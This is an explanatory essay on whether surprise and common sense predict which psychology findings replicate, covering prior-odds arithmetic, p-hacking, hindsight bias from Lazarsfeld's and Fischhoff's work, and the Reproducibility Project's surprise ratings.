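# Common sense as a guide to which psychological findings will replicate, and where it fails

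## The common-sense rule and the reasoning behind it

The common-sense rule is a rule of thumb that surprising findings in psychology will probably fail when other researchers repeat the study, while findings that match everyday experience will probably hold up. Psychologists call a new study that tests the same claim with new data a replication, and they usually count it as a success if the effect is statistically significant and in the original direction. Anyone can apply the rule by asking whether a finding sounds likely, while few readers can run a replication. The rule drew attention after psychologists began repeating published experiments in large numbers in the 2010s and many of the original results did not reappear. In the best-known project, from 2015, only 36% of the replications gave a statistically significant result.

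### Who has proposed it

The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams gave the shortest version of the rule in a February 2021 post, which Fourmilab's *Who Could Have Imagined?* (2021) reproduces. If a study clashes with common sense, he wrote, "you should probably side with commonsense", at least until someone has properly replicated it. The advice applies only to new and untested findings, because good replications outrank intuition.

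Stewart-Williams was commenting on a University of Amsterdam experiment reported in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers, 2020). People without a doctorate in psychology guessed from short descriptions which findings would replicate, and they were right 59% of the time. In an interview for Social Science Space, *What Does It Mean If the Public is Decent at Predicting Replication?* (2020), Hoogeveen and Sarafoglou said that if laypeople think an effect extremely unlikely to replicate, researchers should gather a lot of solid evidence before asking anyone to believe it. Their advice covers only the first half of the rule, about implausible findings, because they hold that plausibility alone does not substantiate a claim.

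D. Stephen Lindsay, a memory researcher at the University of Victoria in Canada, gave an earlier version of the rule in 2015, the year he became interim editor of *Psychological Science*. His editorial on replication that year described a "troubling trio" of features, which Kocalar's glossary entry, *The Troubling Trio*, lists as low statistical power, a surprising result and a p value only slightly below 0.05. Lindsay put the same advice more loosely in an interview, the Association for Psychological Science's *A Commitment to Replicability*, saying that "good clear common sense will get you a long way". He named four reasons for scepticism: the paper reports a single study, the study has few participants, the finding is surprising, or the p value is above 0.01 or 0.02. A paper with all four deserves a great deal of scepticism. He thought interesting findings can be robust, and gave the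 example of the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge something more common or more probable when it comes to mind easily.

So for Lindsay surprise is one warning sign among several, and the others are statistical.

### P values, effect sizes and power

Suppose a researcher gives one group of people a treatment, leaves a second group alone and compares their average scores. The scores will differ a little even if the treatment does nothing, because no two groups of people are alike. The p value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. By convention, psychologists call a result statistically significant if its p value is below 0.05. A researcher who tests a treatment that does nothing therefore has a 5% chance of getting a significant result, which is called a false positive. The probability that a finding is false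 also depends on how likely the hypothesis was to begin with, so it is not the same as the p value, though the two are often confused.

An effect size measures how large the difference between two groups is, in units that allow comparison across studies. A common one, Cohen's d, is the gap between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

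Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. *The N-Pact Factor*, a paper on sample sizes in psychology journals, gives the example of a study that tests 32 people in each of two groups when the true effect is d = 0.5. Its power is about 50%, so it will miss the effect about half the time. Power this low is common. Szucs and Ioannidis (2017), in *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power*, analysed 3,801 papers in psychology and cognitive neuroscience and estimated median power at 12% for small effects, 44% for medium and 73% for large.

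Low power also makes significant results overstate the effect, because only an exaggerated estimate can reach significance when samples are small. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Lindsay Talks Plans for Psychological Science*, Lindsay gives an example from the methodologist Scott Maxwell: among studies with 20 people per group that observe an effect of d = 0.70, the most common true effect is only 0.19.

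Researchers can also raise the false-positive rate above 5% by their own choices, many of which seem harmless when they make them. Psychologists call these choices questionable research practices, or p-hacking. The textbook chapter *Replication* describes a deliberate demonstration from 2011, in which Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn played people either the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" or a control song and then asked for their dates of birth. The Beatles group came out a year and a half younger, a significant difference. The researchers got this result by collecting several measures and reporting only some, dropping conditions, testing extra people when the first result fell short, and adjusting for gender if that helped. Ulrich and Miller (2020), in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*, calculated that having ten moderately correlated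 measures to choose from raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 34%.

### The argument from prior odds

The case for the rule rests on Bayes's theorem, which describes how evidence should change a belief. The theorem starts from the prior odds, the odds that a hypothesis is true before anyone sees the study's data. If surprising hypotheses have low prior odds, significant results supporting them will be wrong more often.

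Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, half of them true, with 50% power and a 5% false-positive rate. Of the 500 true hypotheses, 250 give a significant result. Of the 500 false ones, 25 do so by chance. That makes 275 significant results, of which 250, or 91%, are correct. Other researchers then try to replicate all 275 with 90% power. They confirm 225 of the 250 true findings. A false finding replicates only if chance produces a significant result in the same direction as before. The probability of this is 2.5%, because the 5% splits evenly between the two directions. That adds less than one finding, so about 226 of the 275 replicate, or 82%.

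The same steps with fewer true hypotheses give very different results:

| Of 1,000 hypotheses | Half are true | 10% are true | 2% are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses | 500 | 100 | 20 |
| True and significant (50%) | 250 | 50 | 10 |
| False but significant (5%) | 25 | 45 | 49 |
| Share of significant results that are true | 91% | 53% | 17% |
| True findings that replicate (90%) | 225 | 45 | 9 |
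| False findings that replicate by chance (2.5%) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Share of significant results that replicate | 82% | 49% | 17% |

Every study in the table is equally well run, and nobody has p-hacked anything. The replication rate falls from 82% to 17% only because the researchers in the last column started with worse hypotheses. Ulrich and Miller derive a general formula for this:

replication rate = [π × power × replication power + (1 − π) × 5% × 2.5%] ÷ [π × power + (1 − π) × 5%]

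Here π is the share of tested hypotheses that are true. Ulrich and Miller themselves put the probability of a chance success at 5%, which changes the three rates only slightly, to 82%, 50% and 19%. They conclude that π matters more for replication than questionable research practices do. P-hacking produces more false positives, but it also helps researchers find real effects, which partly offsets the increase in false positives.

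A significant result multiplies the prior odds by the power divided by the false-positive rate, here 50% ÷ 5% = 10, which gives a shortcut for the middle of the table. Odds of 1 to 1 become 10 to 1, odds of 1 to 9 become 10 to 9, and odds of 1 to 49 become 10 to 49. Each part of Lindsay's trio affects this calculation. A surprising finding starts with low odds. Low power shrinks the multiplier. At 20% power it is 4, which gives the 1-to-9 hypothesis a 31% chance of being true. The p value matters because the multiplier of 10 is an average over all significant results, strong and weak. With 50% power, a p value of exactly 0.05 multiplies the odds by only about 3.4, which gives the same hypothesis little more than a one-in-four chance of being true.

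The rates in the table are probably too high for real replications. Wilson and Wixted (2023), in *On the Importance of Modeling the Invisible World of Underlying Effect Sizes*, use the same assumptions as the first column, even prior odds and 50% power, and also find that 91% of significant results are true. Yet they expect only 58% to replicate. Researchers usually choose a replication's sample size from the published effect, which is inflated, so in their model a replication with a nominal power of 92% has a real power of 63%. If we put 63% into the table in place of 90%, the three rates drop to about 58%, 34% and 13%. The columns stay in the same order, which is all the first half of the rule needs. The second half is weakened more, because a familiar and true finding can still fail in a replication that is too small.

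Nobody knows the real share of true hypotheses in psychology. Ulrich and Miller cite estimates of 20% for cognitive psychology and 9% for social psychology, and *Estimating statistical power, posterior probability and publication bias of psychological research* puts the plausible range for psychology at 5% to 20%. The first two estimates come from a 2018 formula by Wilson and Wixted. Replication Index, a website on the credibility of psychological research, has since criticized the formula for assuming that a test of a true hypothesis never comes out in the wrong direction, because low-powered tests sometimes do. In their 2023 paper, Wilson and Wixted call the real share unknowable and choose 50% as the least committal figure. I would not rely on any of these numbers. The argument for the rule compares surprising hypotheses with unsurprising ones, so it holds whatever the average is.

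### What the argument assumes

The comparison depends on two assumptions that the arithmetic cannot establish. One is that surprising findings tend to have low prior odds. In *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2020) support this assumption by distinguishing research that tests a theory from research that forages for interesting effects. A theory that has survived earlier tests narrows the search to places where effects are likely, whereas researchers who forage have little to guide them and aim for eye-catching results that nobody would have predicted. Their example is an experiment in which turning a crank clockwise rather than anticlockwise made people more open to experience. Wilson and Wixted similarly distinguish representative findings, most of which they think are true, from the few that attract attention. In a statement carried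 by Medical Xpress (2024), they wrote that "sensational findings" come from ideas with "low prior odds of being true". The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that findings with more media coverage replicate less well and suggests the same explanation.

This is reasonable, but it is about how researchers choose hypotheses. Only checking forecasts against outcomes can show whether a reader's surprise identifies the hypotheses with low odds.

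The other assumption is that surprising studies are no better run than the rest. Suppose editors held surprising claims to a higher standard and demanded 90% power and a p value below 0.005. The multiplier would then be 180 instead of 10. A significant result would raise a hypothesis's chance of being true from 10% to 95%, and about 86% of such findings would replicate at 90% power. That is higher than the 82% for unsurprising findings from ordinary studies, the opposite of what the rule predicts.

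There is little sign that journals asked for more evidence for surprising claims when they published the studies that later failed to replicate. Lindsay said that surprising findings hold a "magnetic appeal" for psychologists, perhaps because outsiders dismiss the field as the science of the obvious. Hoogeveen and Sarafoglou blame a publishing culture in which researchers had to deliver surprising results to get into prominent journals. Szucs and Ioannidis found that journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite them, published studies with lower statistical power. They did not measure surprise, so this is only indirect evidence against the idea that prestigious journals made up for risky claims with stronger studies. Standards have risen since, and if editors now follow Lindsay's advice and ask for more evidence when a claim is odd, the rule should work less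 well for newer papers.

### What a surprising finding can teach

David Trafimow, a psychologist at New Mexico State University, gives a reason to keep looking for surprising findings even though they are so often wrong. In *The importance of surprising findings in psychology* (2013), he argues that confirming a surprising prediction supports a theory more than confirming an unsurprising one, which also follows from Bayes's theorem. Suppose a theory has a 30% chance of being true and implies a certain result. If that result had a 60% chance of occurring, counting every way it could come about, then observing it raises the theory's probability to 30 ÷ 60, or 50%. If the result had only a 35% chance, observing it raises the theory's probability to 86%.

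The two uses of the theorem are compatible. Trafimow's gain depends on the prediction being confirmed, and a single significant result from a small study is weak confirmation. A surprising finding is therefore worth replicating before anyone believes it. Wilson and Wixted conclude that unlikely findings that attract attention should get large, preregistered replications, in which researchers fix their plans and analyses in advance, and that everyday research should get less effort.

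Trafimow adds the qualification that any prediction rests on both a theory and auxiliary assumptions, which connect the theory to something a researcher can observe. For example, in the nineteenth century nobody could test a theory about the chemical composition of stars until spectroscopy linked the elements to patterns of light. A psychological finding can be surprising because the theory is unlikely or because nobody expected the method to work. Trafimow thinks that only the first kind of surprise advances the science, and that most surprises in psychology are of the second kind, which he sums up as "you got that to work!". If everyone already accepts a theory, even a very clever experiment can raise its probability only slightly.

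For someone forecasting replications, however, a surprising method is as bad a sign as a surprising theory, because a replication repeats the method. Hoogeveen and Sarafoglou mention an experiment in which people became less religious after they looked at a picture of Rodin's sculpture *The Thinker*, which was supposed to make them think analytically. The result did not replicate, and the original researchers later called the study silly. The broader theory, that analytical thinking and religious belief are connected, may still be right, so a reader who correctly predicted the failed replication would have learned very little about religion.

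### Surprising to whom

The rule's proponents do not all mean the same thing by surprise. Lindsay was advising journal editors and readers of research papers, for whom a surprising finding is one that does not fit what the field already knows. Hoogeveen and colleagues asked laypeople, who can be surprised by a finding that fits what the field knows, or unsurprised by one that does not.

Stewart-Williams himself gives examples of findings that surprise only the public. In *Top 10 Most Replicable Findings from Behavior Genetics, Part 2* (2026), he warns that some of the most dependable results in that field may strike readers as "counterintuitive or even obviously wrong", including the finding that upbringing matters far less than people think. A specialist who knows the many studies behind that claim has good reason to consider it likely. A parent who has watched two children grow up has hardly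 any evidence about it, because siblings usually share a home as well as half their genes.

Trafimow describes the opposite case, from his own work. Social psychologists widely accepted that people judging others neglect the situation and attribute too much to character. In his experiment he led participants to expect that someone was kind, or unkind, either at work or at home, and then tested their memory for that person's behaviour in both places. People usually remember behaviour that contradicts their expectations better than behaviour that fits. Participants did so only for the setting they had been told about, which means they had paid attention to the situation, contrary to the accepted theory. Someone outside the field would probably not have been surprised that people expect a colleague to behave differently at home.

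Specialists can also be surprised by a simple prevalence figure. Wilfred, Becker and colleagues (2021), in *Binge eating among older women*, found that 26.5% of 185 women aged 60 and over reported binge eating at least weekly, more than the few earlier studies had found. They recognised their result as surprising, the second item of Lindsay's trio, and checked the rate in two further samples. The rates there were lower, at 20.4% and 19.0%, but the finding did not disappear. These samples were small and differed from the first in their questions and participants, so this is a loose replication.

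In principle, a specialist's surprise at a finding should be a better guide than a layperson's to whether it will replicate, because prior odds should reflect all the evidence and specialists have more of it. But some of that evidence is published studies, and in a field with many false positives, specialists may have learned to find strange results normal. Laypeople have not read those studies. If they have an advantage, it is in areas where they have evidence from everyday life.

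## The American Soldier: findings that seemed obvious in both directions

Specialists and laypeople can both overrate their common sense if they judge a finding only after hearing it. A well-known example comes from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld's 1949 review of *The American Soldier*, in which Samuel Stouffer and his colleagues reported the US Army's surveys of its soldiers' attitudes during the Second World War. Some critics thought the work told them nothing new. In *Hindsight Devalues Science*, a blog post about the episode, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) quotes the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., who dismissed such studies as "ponderous demonstrations" of common sense.

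### Lazarsfeld's list

Lazarsfeld presented six statements as survey findings, though each was the opposite of what the surveys had found. He followed each with a remark a bored reader might make. For example, he wrote that Southerners coped better than Northerners with the heat of the South Sea islands, and added that of course they were used to hot weather. He then told readers that the findings were reversed, and that they would have called the real results obvious too if he had given those first.

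The table shows three of his pairs. Explanations for the true versions come to mind just as easily as explanations for the false ones.

| Question | False version | What the surveys found |
|---|---|---|
| Who had better morale in the Army? | Men from the country, who were used to hardship | Men from the city, who were used to crowds and to taking orders |
| When were soldiers keenest to go home? | During the fighting, when they might be killed | After the German surrender, when they no longer had comrades to stand by |
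| Who was keener on promotion? | White soldiers | Black soldiers, for whom rank brought respect that civilian life denied them |

The false version of the third finding has had at least two explanations. Lazarsfeld's imaginary reader appealed to a racist stereotype about ambition. A 2007 psychology textbook, which a commenter quotes below Yudkowsky's post, gives the same false finding a more modern explanation, that Black soldiers knew prejudice left them little chance and so did not torment themselves by hoping. Ideas about common sense had changed a great deal in between, but the false finding still sounded right. When the textbook authors' students learned the real results, they quickly explained those as well.

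The list has weaknesses as evidence. Lazarsfeld was close to the project: the Social Science Research Council's *The American Soldier 40 Years Later* lists him as a co-author of the project's fourth volume. He chose the six items himself, to make a point. One is not a true reversal, because the surveys found that Southerners coped with the heat no better than Northerners, not worse. He also had no data on what readers would have said. Yudkowsky cites a 1983 study that collected some, by Daphna Baratz at Stanford. She showed students either a real finding or its reverse, for example that people spend a larger share of their income in prosperous times than in a recession. Students tended to say they would have predicted whichever version they read.

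### What knowing the outcome does to a judgement

Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know a result to think they would have predicted it. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and four possible endings. One group learned nothing about the ending. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different ending as the true one, so three of them received false information. All the students then estimated how probable each ending had been, given the passage.

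| Ending | Estimate from students told no ending | Estimate from students told that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The figures in the last column come from four separate groups of 20 students, and they add up to 171%. Only one ending can happen, so the four endings cannot all have been that likely. Fischhoff compared informed and uninformed students 24 times, across four events and six versions of the experiment. The informed students gave the reported ending a higher probability every time, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

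Knowing the ending also changed which facts students thought mattered. In the Gurkha passage, British officers learned caution only after serious setbacks. In one version of the experiment, students told that the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 out of 7, and students told that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. The remarks on Lazarsfeld's list work the same way, because the reader starts from the result and looks for a fact that leads to it.

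Learning how something ended can be a good reason to revise an estimate, as Fischhoff acknowledged. If the Gurkhas won, they were perhaps stronger than the passage suggested. He therefore told 80 other students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated the reported ending 9.2 percentage points more likely, on average, than students who had not been told. Averaged over the four events, uninformed students gave the true ending a probability of 25.5%, about what blind guessing among four options would give, so their intuition was almost no help in predicting these events. Students who had learned the true ending thought they would have given it 36%, which overestimated how much their intuition would have helped.

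People make the same error when they recall their own predictions. In a study with Ruth Beyth, Fischhoff asked students to forecast events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as whether he would meet Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events they believed had happened. Warnings do not seem to help much either. According to *I knew it all along*, the bias persisted in a 1977 study even when Fischhoff explained it to participants and told them to avoid it.

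### Results of scientific studies

Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, applied the same idea to research. They were concerned with observers who claim that a study's results were so predictable that nobody needed to run it. Their participants read descriptions of experiments. One group learned the results, and the other considered the same results only as possibilities. According to the summary in Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023), *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, participants who knew the results found them less surprising and thought them more likely to replicate. This is a problem for the common-sense rule, which uses a reader's surprise to predict replication, because simply being told a result changes both the surprise and the prediction.

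Gilad Feldman's group at the University of Hong Kong has repeated both classic designs. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) ran Fischhoff's second experiment, in which people try to ignore the ending, with 890 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.60. They also ran the first experiment from the 1977 paper with 608 participants and found d = 0.40. An effect of d = 0.40 means that a random person who knows the result will rate it as more foreseeable than a random person who does not about 61% of the time. The group also tested whether people show hindsight bias about the replicability of hindsight bias.

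An online atlas of replications kept by FORRT, an open-science organisation, lists two failed replications of Fischhoff's 1975 experiment alongside Feldman's successful one. In one of the failures, Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil. They found no significant difference, and an effect of only d = 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. The other, from 2024, also combined the replication with questions about depressive symptoms, so the two may not be independent. The bias is likely to be real, because the 2021 replications cover both designs and each had more participants than the one by Seda and colleagues, but its size seems to vary a good deal between samples and materials.

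Munnich and colleagues found little hindsight bias in two experiments, with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students. Participants read about four published studies, on topics such as television and language delay in small children. Some learned the result, some learned the result and an explanation, and some learned neither. Knowing the result did not reliably change how likely people thought it was to replicate. The groups were small, though, with about 37 people each in the first experiment and 55 in the second. If the true effect is d = 0.40, a comparison of two such groups has only about a 40% chance of detecting it in the first experiment and about 55% in the second. The researchers also suggest that the bias may have disappeared because everyone had to explain how the study could have come out differently before rating it.

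They also found that participants who were more surprised by a result thought it less likely to replicate. This held for all four studies in the first experiment (correlations from −0.24 to −0.47) and for three of the four in the second. Ordinary readers therefore already apply the common-sense rule without being prompted.

### Proverbs and their opposites

Yudkowsky's post also quotes the magazine editor Cullen Murphy, who complained that every conclusion of social science can already be found in an encyclopedia of quotations. This is true, but such a book also contains the opposite conclusions. For example, it would include both "absence makes the heart grow fonder" and "out of sight, out of mind."

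In 1986 the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen tested how people respond to such contradictions by giving students real proverbs and reversed versions of them. Most students who read "Fear is stronger than love" rated it as true, and so did most of those who read "Love is stronger than fear". People find it easy to think both versions true, even though Tracy, Patterson and Halpert (2003) note in *Evaluating Proverbs by Predicting their Truth*, from the same research, that people rate the quality of proverbs more highly when they think them truer.

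Teigen's result is weaker evidence about research findings than it looks. A proverb does not specify when it applies, and fear may well be stronger than love in a burning building and weaker in a marriage, so someone can accept both versions without contradiction. A finding about morale in basic training concerns particular men at a particular time, so only one version can be right. Short newspaper descriptions of psychology experiments are more like proverbs, because they often leave out the conditions.

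### Judging before the result, and reversing it

Calling a finding obvious counts as a forecast only if the person does so before learning the result. Suppose a reader cannot predict which findings will replicate, and the probabilities she would have given in advance to the actual outcomes are spread evenly between 30% and 70%. Half of them are above 50%, so she would have predicted correctly half the time. If hindsight adds ten points to each, she will remember predicting correctly three-quarters of the time and conclude that she has good common sense.

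Reading an original finding makes it seem more likely, while reading that it failed to replicate makes it seem foolish from the start. The researchers behind the Rodin experiment called it silly after the replication had failed, so their remark is not evidence that they or anyone else could have predicted the failure. Lists of famous failures are poor evidence for the common-sense rule because readers already know how the replications turned out. The laypeople in the Amsterdam experiment made real forecasts, since they had to guess from the descriptions alone. The value of any set of surprise ratings, including those from the 2015 replication project, depends on what the raters already knew.

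Forecasters have to know the original finding to predict whether it will replicate. Some of the confidence it gives them is justified, since a significant result is evidence. To see how much comes from hindsight, a reader can write down a prediction after reading only the method. A reader who already knows the result can reverse it and ask whether the reversed version would also sound obvious. If it would, the sense of obviousness is no help, and the forecast should rest on other things, such as the base rate (the share of similar findings that replicate) and the strength of the study.

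The check works best on someone who has not seen the answer. In a rerun of the *Hindsight Devalues Science* discussion, a reader proposed flipping a coin for each claim to decide whether to show the real finding or its reverse, so that people can't assume every claim is false. People checking their own reactions should look for only one or two reasons for the reversed result. Munnich and colleagues describe an experiment on the Gurkha war in which people who listed two thoughts about a different ending came to see it as more likely, while people who had to list ten came to see it as less likely, apparently because they struggled to think of that many.

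When a finding fails to replicate, the new study usually shows no clear difference, as with the Southerners in the heat, and much less often a clear effect in the other direction. Hirt and Markman (1995) proposed in *Multiple Explanation* that considering any plausible alternative reduces bias, even if it is not the opposite. So besides asking whether the reverse would have sounded obvious, a reader can also ask whether "it made no difference" would have.

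### Pliable common sense can still carry information

Lazarsfeld's list shows that people can explain almost any result, but it doesn't show that they are unable to predict results. A football fan can explain convincingly why the best team in the league lost to the worst, and will still make money by betting on the best team. Hindsight makes common sense look better than it is, but that doesn't make it worthless.

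Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post made a version of this reply. One suspected that someone had picked the examples to fool readers, and argued that it is "hard to hide important truths about people, from people". The example was severe lack of sleep, which almost everyone expects to do harm. The reversed finding, that going without sleep has no ill effects, sounds absurd, so the real finding passes the reversed-result check. People's confidence in it rests on a great deal of experience, but few readers in 1949 had comparable experience of how recruits from farms and cities got through basic training.

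Even on Lazarsfeld's own list, readers found some items less convincing than others. Several commenters correctly doubted the claim that Black soldiers from the South preferred Southern white officers to Northern ones. But they reported their doubts after reading that the claims were false, so some of the doubts may have come from hindsight.

Researchers can settle the matter by scoring predictions. Someone who believed all six of Lazarsfeld's statements would score zero, well below the 50% expected from guessing, but only because Lazarsfeld chose statements that would mislead people. To measure how well common sense does on average, researchers need findings that nobody selected for their effect on readers, and judgements from people who do not yet know which findings held up.

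## The Reproducibility Project and its surprise ratings

In the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, 270 researchers repeated 100 published studies that nobody had picked for their effect on readers. The project also supplied ratings of how surprising each finding was. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported the results, including the well-known 36% success rate.

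### How the project worked

The organisers took their studies from the 2008 issues of three journals. *Psychological Science* covers the whole discipline, the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* covers social psychology, and the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: Learning, Memory, and Cognition* covers cognitive psychology. One article claimed that women's preference for single or attached men depends on how likely the women are to conceive. To limit cherry-picking, the organisers first offered teams only the first 20 articles from each journal, then released ten more at a time when the remaining articles became hard to match with teams. By default, a team repeated the last experiment in the article and tested one key result. Teams mostly passed over studies that needed unusual participants or equipment, such as macaques or brain scanners, so the sample leans towards simple,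 cheap experiments.

Each team asked the original authors for their materials, and 89 of the 100 teams obtained some or all of them. The teams then wrote a procedure and analysis plan, usually sent it to the original authors for criticism, and registered it publicly before collecting data. The original authors endorsed 69 of the designs and still had concerns about 11. Teams aimed for at least 80% power to detect the published effect, and average power was 92%.

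Of the 100 original studies, 97 had reported a positive result. If all 97 effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 of the replications should have been significant, but only 35 were. The average effect size, measured as a correlation from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), fell from 0.40 in the originals to 0.20 in the replications. The replication teams judged that they had replicated the original result in 39 of the 100 cases.

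Social psychology did much worse than cognitive psychology. Only 14 of 55 social findings replicated (25%), against 21 of 42 cognitive ones (50%).

| Field and journal | Replicated | Average original effect | Average replication effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social, *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* | 7 of 31 (23%) | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Social, *Psychological Science* | 7 of 24 (29%) | 0.39 | 0.21 |
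| Cognitive, *Journal of Experimental Psychology* | 13 of 27 (48%) | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Cognitive, *Psychological Science* | 8 of 15 (53%) | 0.53 | 0.29 |

The average effect fell by about 0.2 in every row. Social psychology started with smaller effects, so less was left to detect. Cognitive psychologists are also more likely to test the same people in every condition, which makes their comparisons more precise.

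### Who rated the findings, and what they knew

The surprise ratings came from 129 people, none of whom rated a study that their own team was replicating. For each study, they read the report the replication team had written before collecting data, which gave the background, the original effect, the procedure and the planned analysis. They then answered "To what extent is the key effect a surprising or counterintuitive outcome?" on a scale from 1 (not at all surprising) to 6 (extremely surprising). Raters saw the studies in random order and rated as many as they liked, about four each on average. The mean rating was 3.07, close to "somewhat surprising", and the averages for single findings ranged from 1.33 to 5.33.

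The raters were probably not laypeople. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, describe them as authors who took part in the project. This fits the Collaboration's account if project members rated studies that other teams were replicating. Their surprise would then be closer to a specialist's than to a layperson's.

The ratings are nearly forecasts, because the reports contained no replication results. However, the Collaboration did not state when the rating took place, and the list included a dozen studies for which teams were still collecting data while others had finished, so a rater could in principle have heard how a finished replication turned out. The raters also knew the original result, which tends to make a finding seem less surprising. This hindsight problem is much worse for another rating in the same dataset,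 in which the teams said how surprised they were by their own replication results. That rating correlates more strongly with success, at −0.47, but the teams gave it after seeing the outcome, so the correlation shows only that failures surprised them more than successes did.

### What a correlation of −0.24 is worth

Surprising findings did replicate less often. The correlation between the surprise rating and replication success was −0.244, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect one. The Collaboration compared it with other features of the original studies:

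| Feature of the original study | Correlation with replication success |
|---|---|
| P value | −0.327 |
| Effect size | 0.304 |
| Surprise rating | −0.244 |
| Sample size | −0.150 |
| Importance of the result | −0.105 |
| Experience and expertise of the original team | −0.072 |

Surprise ranks third, a little behind the two statistical measures. With only 97 findings, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.05 and −0.42. The ratings were also noisy, because each finding received only four or five. If half of the variation in the averaged ratings were noise, a perfectly measured surprise rating would correlate with replication success at about −0.35.

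A forecaster can use the correlation of −0.244 to turn surprise ratings into probabilities of replication. If she starts from the base rate of 36%, her forecast should fall by about 12 percentage points for each standard deviation of surprise, which is 0.87 points on the scale. A finding rated 3.1 gets a forecast of 36%, one rated 3.9 ("moderately surprising") gets about 24%, and one rated 2.2 ("slightly surprising") gets about 48%.

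These adjustments are worthwhile, but they rarely change a yes-or-no prediction. Predicting that every finding will fail to replicate is right for 62 of the 97, or 64%. Surprise ratings raise the forecast chance of replication above 50% only for the least surprising findings, roughly one in nine, and predicting success for those adds about one correct prediction. By contrast, 20 of the 32 findings with an original p value below 0.001 replicated, so predicting success for that group and failure for the rest gives 70 correct predictions, or 72%.

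The Brier score allows a fairer comparison because it depends on how good the probabilities are as well as on whether the guesses are correct. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Brier score on the 97 findings |
|---|---|
| 50% for every finding | 0.250 |
| 36% for every finding | 0.231 |
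| 36%, adjusted for the surprise rating | about 0.217 |
| 25% for social findings, 50% for cognitive ones | 0.216 |
| 63% if the original p value was below 0.001, otherwise 23% | 0.196 |

All the scores below the first row are too favorable, because the probabilities come from the same findings they are scored on, and the 0.001 cut-off looks good partly in hindsight. The ranking is still informative. The surprise rating predicted replication about as well as knowing whether a study belonged to social or cognitive psychology.

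The surprise ratings may partly overlap with subject area. Dougherty and Horne reported that findings in journals with a higher impact factor received slightly higher surprise ratings, and among these three journals impact factor is related to subject area. If raters found social psychology more surprising overall, some of the correlation of −0.244 reflects the gap between the two fields. Separating the effects of surprise and field would require comparing surprising and unsurprising findings within each field.

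Another result fits the prior-odds argument poorly. If surprising findings fail because more of them reflect no real effect, their effects should shrink most in replication. The Collaboration found only a weak correlation, 0.10, between surprise and the drop in effect size. In a model that weighted studies by their precision, the relationship was practically zero. So surprising findings may have failed more often mainly because their effects were small to begin with.

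The raters also had few outlandish claims to judge, because the project replicated representative findings. Wilson and Wixted contrast it with replications of implausible claims, such as that plotting two points far apart on a graph makes people feel more distant from their families. In a set with more such claims, surprise ratings would probably predict replication better.

### A reanalysis with four predictors

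Dougherty and Horne used the 2015 data to test whether marks of academic prestige predict replication. Their predictors were citations to the paper, citations to its first author, the prestige of the author's institution and the surprise rating. Only surprise had a fairly strong link with success, with more surprising findings less likely to replicate (coefficient −0.66, 95% interval −1.23 to −0.12).

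The coefficient comes from a logistic regression, which models the odds that a finding replicates. If the coefficient is per point on the six-point scale, each extra point of surprise multiplies those odds by about 0.52. A finding of average surprise would have a 36% chance of replicating, one a point higher about 23%, and one two points higher about 13%. These figures are close to the forecasts from the simple correlation. At the ends of the interval, each extra point would cut the odds by 11% or by 71%.

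Dougherty and Horne also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. They found the data 1.58 times more likely if surprise has no effect than if it has one, but they treat any ratio below 3 in either direction as uninformative. The interval excludes zero while the Bayes factor slightly favours no effect because the interval shows which values are plausible if surprise has some effect, whereas the Bayes factor also penalises the hypothesis of an effect for allowing much larger effects than the data showed. Together, the results are weak evidence that surprise matters.

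The other three coefficients were much closer to zero, partly because of their units. The coefficient for one extra citation, for example, is bound to be tiny. But all three intervals included zero, so there is no good evidence that prestige helped.

This analysis was exploratory and left out the p value and the effect size, so it compares surprise only with weak predictors. Neither the Collaboration's table nor the reanalysis shows whether surprise still helps a forecaster who has already seen the original statistics.

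### Estimating prior odds from reversed results

In 2018 Wilson and Wixted used the project's data to estimate how often psychologists test true hypotheses. Their method counts replications that point in the opposite direction from the original. If there is no effect, a replication is equally likely to come out on either side of zero, so half of these replications should reverse. They assumed that a real effect never reverses, so they estimated the share of false findings as twice the share of reversals.

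About 25% of the replications in social psychology reversed, which implies that about half of the original significant findings were false. Dividing these even odds by the multiplier of 10 from the first section gives odds of 1 to 10 before the result, or a 9% chance that a tested hypothesis was true. Ulrich and Miller cite this estimate for social psychology, against 20% for cognitive psychology. This difference would explain why social findings replicated half as often as cognitive ones, even if the two fields work equally carefully.

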